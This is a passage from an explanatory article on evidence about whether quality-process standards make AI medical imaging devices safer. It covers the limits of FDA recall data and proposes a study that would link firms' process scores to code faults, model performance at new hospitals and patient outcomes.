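A larger number of reports does not mean that a device is more dangerous either. The database does not record how often people use each device, and a product with ten times as many users will tend to have more reports. Babic and colleagues note that the two products with the most reports may simply have unusually diligent manufacturers. This makes it hard to judge process standards by their results. ISO 13485 requires firms to handle complaints and investigate problems, so a firm with a good process may report more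 incidents and recall more products than a careless competitor whose devices are worse. Publicly traded companies made about half the devices that Lee and colleagues studied but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest investor pressure as a cause, but larger sales and more thorough reporting could have the same effect.

### No devices to compare with

To learn whether a process makes devices safer, researchers need to compare devices made with it to devices made without it, or at least with much less of it. FDA's list has no such comparison group because every manufacturer on it has to meet quality system rules. Unregulated software would not help much either, because it has different purposes and its makers have no duty to report failures.

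Comparing devices whose public summaries mention compliance with an international safety standard with devices whose summaries don't would mostly compare how firms write summaries. Lin and colleagues found that 347 of 691 summaries (50%) did not mention compliance with any such standard, but a firm may follow a standard that its summary leaves out. Many of the standards that Lin and colleagues counted also concern electrical safety or image formats.

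Even a real difference in compliance would be hard to interpret, because firms with excellent records may also have more money, more experienced engineers and better access to patient data, any of which could make their models better. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, looked at a wider set of safeguards, including how hospitals oversee AI, and concluded that evidence that these safeguards reduce harm to patients "remains limited". This conclusion reflects a lack of research and gives no reason to think that the safeguards fail.

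### A study that could answer the question

Recalls are too rare to be the main outcome. If firms with a weak process recalled 5% of their devices and firms with a strong one recalled 2.5%, researchers would need about 900 devices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The total, about 1,800 devices, is more than FDA's whole list.

A study that measured the devices directly would need far fewer of them. Researchers could choose 60 authorised devices that look for disease in medical images, and ask one group of assessors to score each firm's process on the quality of its requirements, traceability, data records and change control. These assessors would not know how well the device works. Some firms treat a standard as paperwork and others take it seriously, so the scores should vary even though every firm complies.

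A second group, who had not seen the scores, would test each product's ordinary code with awkward inputs, such as flipped images, two patients with the same name and a network that fails halfway through a transfer. They would then run each model on images from hospitals that had no part in its development and compare its sensitivity there with the firm's reported figure. Sixty devices would give an 80% chance of detecting a moderate correlation, of about 0.35, between process scores and the results of either test.

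If the reasoning behind IEC 62304 is right, firms with higher scores should have fewer faults in their ordinary code. It is harder to predict whether their models would perform more reliably in new hospitals. Careful data records might help a team notice that all its images of collapsed lungs came from one make of scanner. If the scores predicted code faults but not model performance, regulators would have good evidence that the process assures only part of the device.

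This would still leave the problem that rich, experienced firms may do well at everything. A regulator could deal with it by introducing a new requirement in random order. For example, it could randomly choose half of a group of volunteer firms and have an independent team verify their next model, while the other half waited a year. Any consistent difference between the halves would then be due to the requirement or to chance.

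The last step would be to follow patients. Hospitals would record how many images each version of the software had processed, and a second radiologist would reread a random sample of the images it did not flag. Researchers would also search hospital records for patients who came back with the condition after a negative reading. Large studies of this kind are feasible. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a trial in Kenya that randomly assigned groups to work with or without an AI assistant, and followed 9,691 patients to see whether treatment had failed after 14 days.

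Access is probably a bigger obstacle than cost. The assessors would need records that firms now show only to auditors and regulators, and firms have little reason to volunteer for a test that might embarrass them. In 2007 the National Research Council argued that patients treated with a potentially lethal device should be able to find out how it was evaluated, just as they can look up a medicine's side effects. A regulator that agreed could make taking part a condition of authorisation.
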